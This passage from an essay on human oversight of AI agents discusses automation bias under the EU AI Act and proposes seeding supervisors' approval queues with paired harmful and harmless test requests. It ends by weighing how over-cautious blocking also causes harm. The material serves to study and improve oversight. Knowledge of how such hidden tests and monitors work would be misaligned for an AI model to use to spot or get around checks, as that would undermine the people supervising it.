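A different problem, according to Laux and Ruschemeier, is that the Act assigns the duty to the wrong party, or at least to too few parties. The provider who builds the system has to make awareness of automation bias possible, but the bias appears in the organization that uses the system, where workload and pressure from managers may contribute. That organization has to assign people with the necessary skills, but Article 14 doesn't make it responsible for their awareness of the bias. The duty would also be hard to enforce, because proving that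 a decision was biased usually requires knowing what the unbiased decision would have been.

Awareness of bias may not change much. In a trial, doctors given a checklist designed to counter bias did no better. Laux and Ruschemeier recommend that the technical standards that will accompany the Act refer to the latest research on automation bias. They also ask whether the law should regulate the bias itself instead of only awareness of it.

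The duties for high-risk systems don't apply yet. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026) reports that an amendment in force since July 27, 2026 postponed them to December 2, 2027, or to August 2, 2028 for AI in products that other EU safety laws already cover, such as machinery. An agent that manages a small company's backups probably wouldn't count as high-risk, but one that helps decide asylum claims could.

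### How to measure oversight

An approval log seldom records which requests were harmful, so a company that wants to measure oversight could add test requests whose correct answers it knows. Anthropic's experiment did this once per tester and used only harmful requests. A fuller version would also include harmless ones and change what happens when people don't respond. Nobody seems to have tried all of this together with people who supervise AI agents.

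The test requests should come in matched pairs. For example, both requests use the same command to delete old snapshots, but the details of one show that every file has a second copy, while the details of the other show that one contract has no other copy. Anyone who reads the details can tell the two apart. As in Anthropic's experiment, the harmful command should never run.

The company would then count how many harmful test actions the supervisor approved and how many harmless ones they needlessly intervened in, including by refusing them or making edits that made them worse. It could use both counts to calculate the supervisor's sensitivity and criterion.

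A randomly chosen half of the test requests should use a consent arrangement, and the other half should use a veto arrangement. The table shows how we expect different tendencies to affect the results.

| Supervisor's tendency | Under consent | Under veto |
|---|---|---|
| Wants to see the world changed | Allows more | Allows more |
| Wants to do something personally | Responds more, either way | Stops more |
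| Follows the default or isn't looking | Allows less | Allows more |
| Trusts the agent too much | Allows more | Allows more |

Wanting change and trusting the agent produce the same pattern. To separate them, the agent could sometimes recommend leaving everything as it is.

Test requests have to be rare, or people will start looking for them, as the volunteers in the experiment by Hossain and colleagues may have done. Suppose 20 engineers each answer 50 requests a day, and one request in 200 is a harmful test. The company would collect 50 results in two working weeks, enough to measure a refusal rate near 50% to within about 14 percentage points. After eight weeks, the margin would be about 7 points. These results would be enough to compare two screens that differ as much as the best and worst in Hossain's experiment, but not to rank individual engineers.

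Telling engineers their test results could also change the behavior the tests are meant to measure. In interviews by Dissanayake and colleagues, one person said that finding an invented article among an AI's sources "snapped me out of it" and reminded them to check more. An engineer who learns at once that they approved a harmful test request may likewise be more careful for the next hour. That could make test requests useful as training, but for measurement it would be better to give the results at the end of the week. Managers should also avoid using the results to punish people, since an engineer who fears blame can avoid wrongful approvals by refusing every request.

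### When caution does harm

A serious objection to all these measures is that they slow agents down, and delay does harm too. Passi and Singh observe that agents lose much of their practical value if users must review every action. In an emergency, waiting can do more harm than acting by mistake. Suppose an agent detects what looks like an intruder copying customer records and asks an engineer for permission to disconnect the server. If stopping a real theft does 100 units of good and disconnecting the server by mistake does 10 units of harm, the engineer should approve unless the chance of a false alarm is above 91%. Waiting for certainty in this case would be omission bias.

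The trial of the warfarin alert shows that blocking risky actions can also block necessary ones. The approval screen organized around consequences had a milder version of this problem, since people using it also refused more harmless requests. If refusing a harmless request counts as a loss of 1 and approving a harmful one as a loss of 100, we can use the refusal rates from the screen experiment to calculate the total loss per 1,000 requests.

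| Share of requests that are harmful | Short description | Organized screen |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 633 | 382 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 138 | 166 |

The organized screen is much better when one request in 100 is harmful, but slightly worse when one in 1,000 is. The two screens do equally well at about one in 530. The calculation leaves out the extra reading time, which would add almost five hours per 1,000 requests. It also assumes that people would refuse as often as they did in the experiment, but they would probably refuse fewer harmful and harmless requests alike if harmful ones were rare. Still, it shows that a screen can reduce wrongful approvals and leave a company worse off.

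The objection is therefore strongest against measures that apply to every action. It is weaker against a detailed request that appears only before actions where harm is more likely or more serious, such as deleting the last copy of a file or paying a new supplier. For emergencies, a company can decide in advance which reversible steps an agent may take without asking, such as disconnecting a server for ten minutes while it contacts the engineer.

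Designers can also reduce the harm a refusal does. Anthropic notes that even a 0.4% rate of wrongful blocks would be a serious problem in long tasks if each block ended the session. Because the agent receives the reason and tries something else, a wrongful block usually means only one more attempt. The same could apply when a person refuses. If the engineer refuses to let the agent delete the snapshots, it could look for another disk with enough space and still finish the backup that night.
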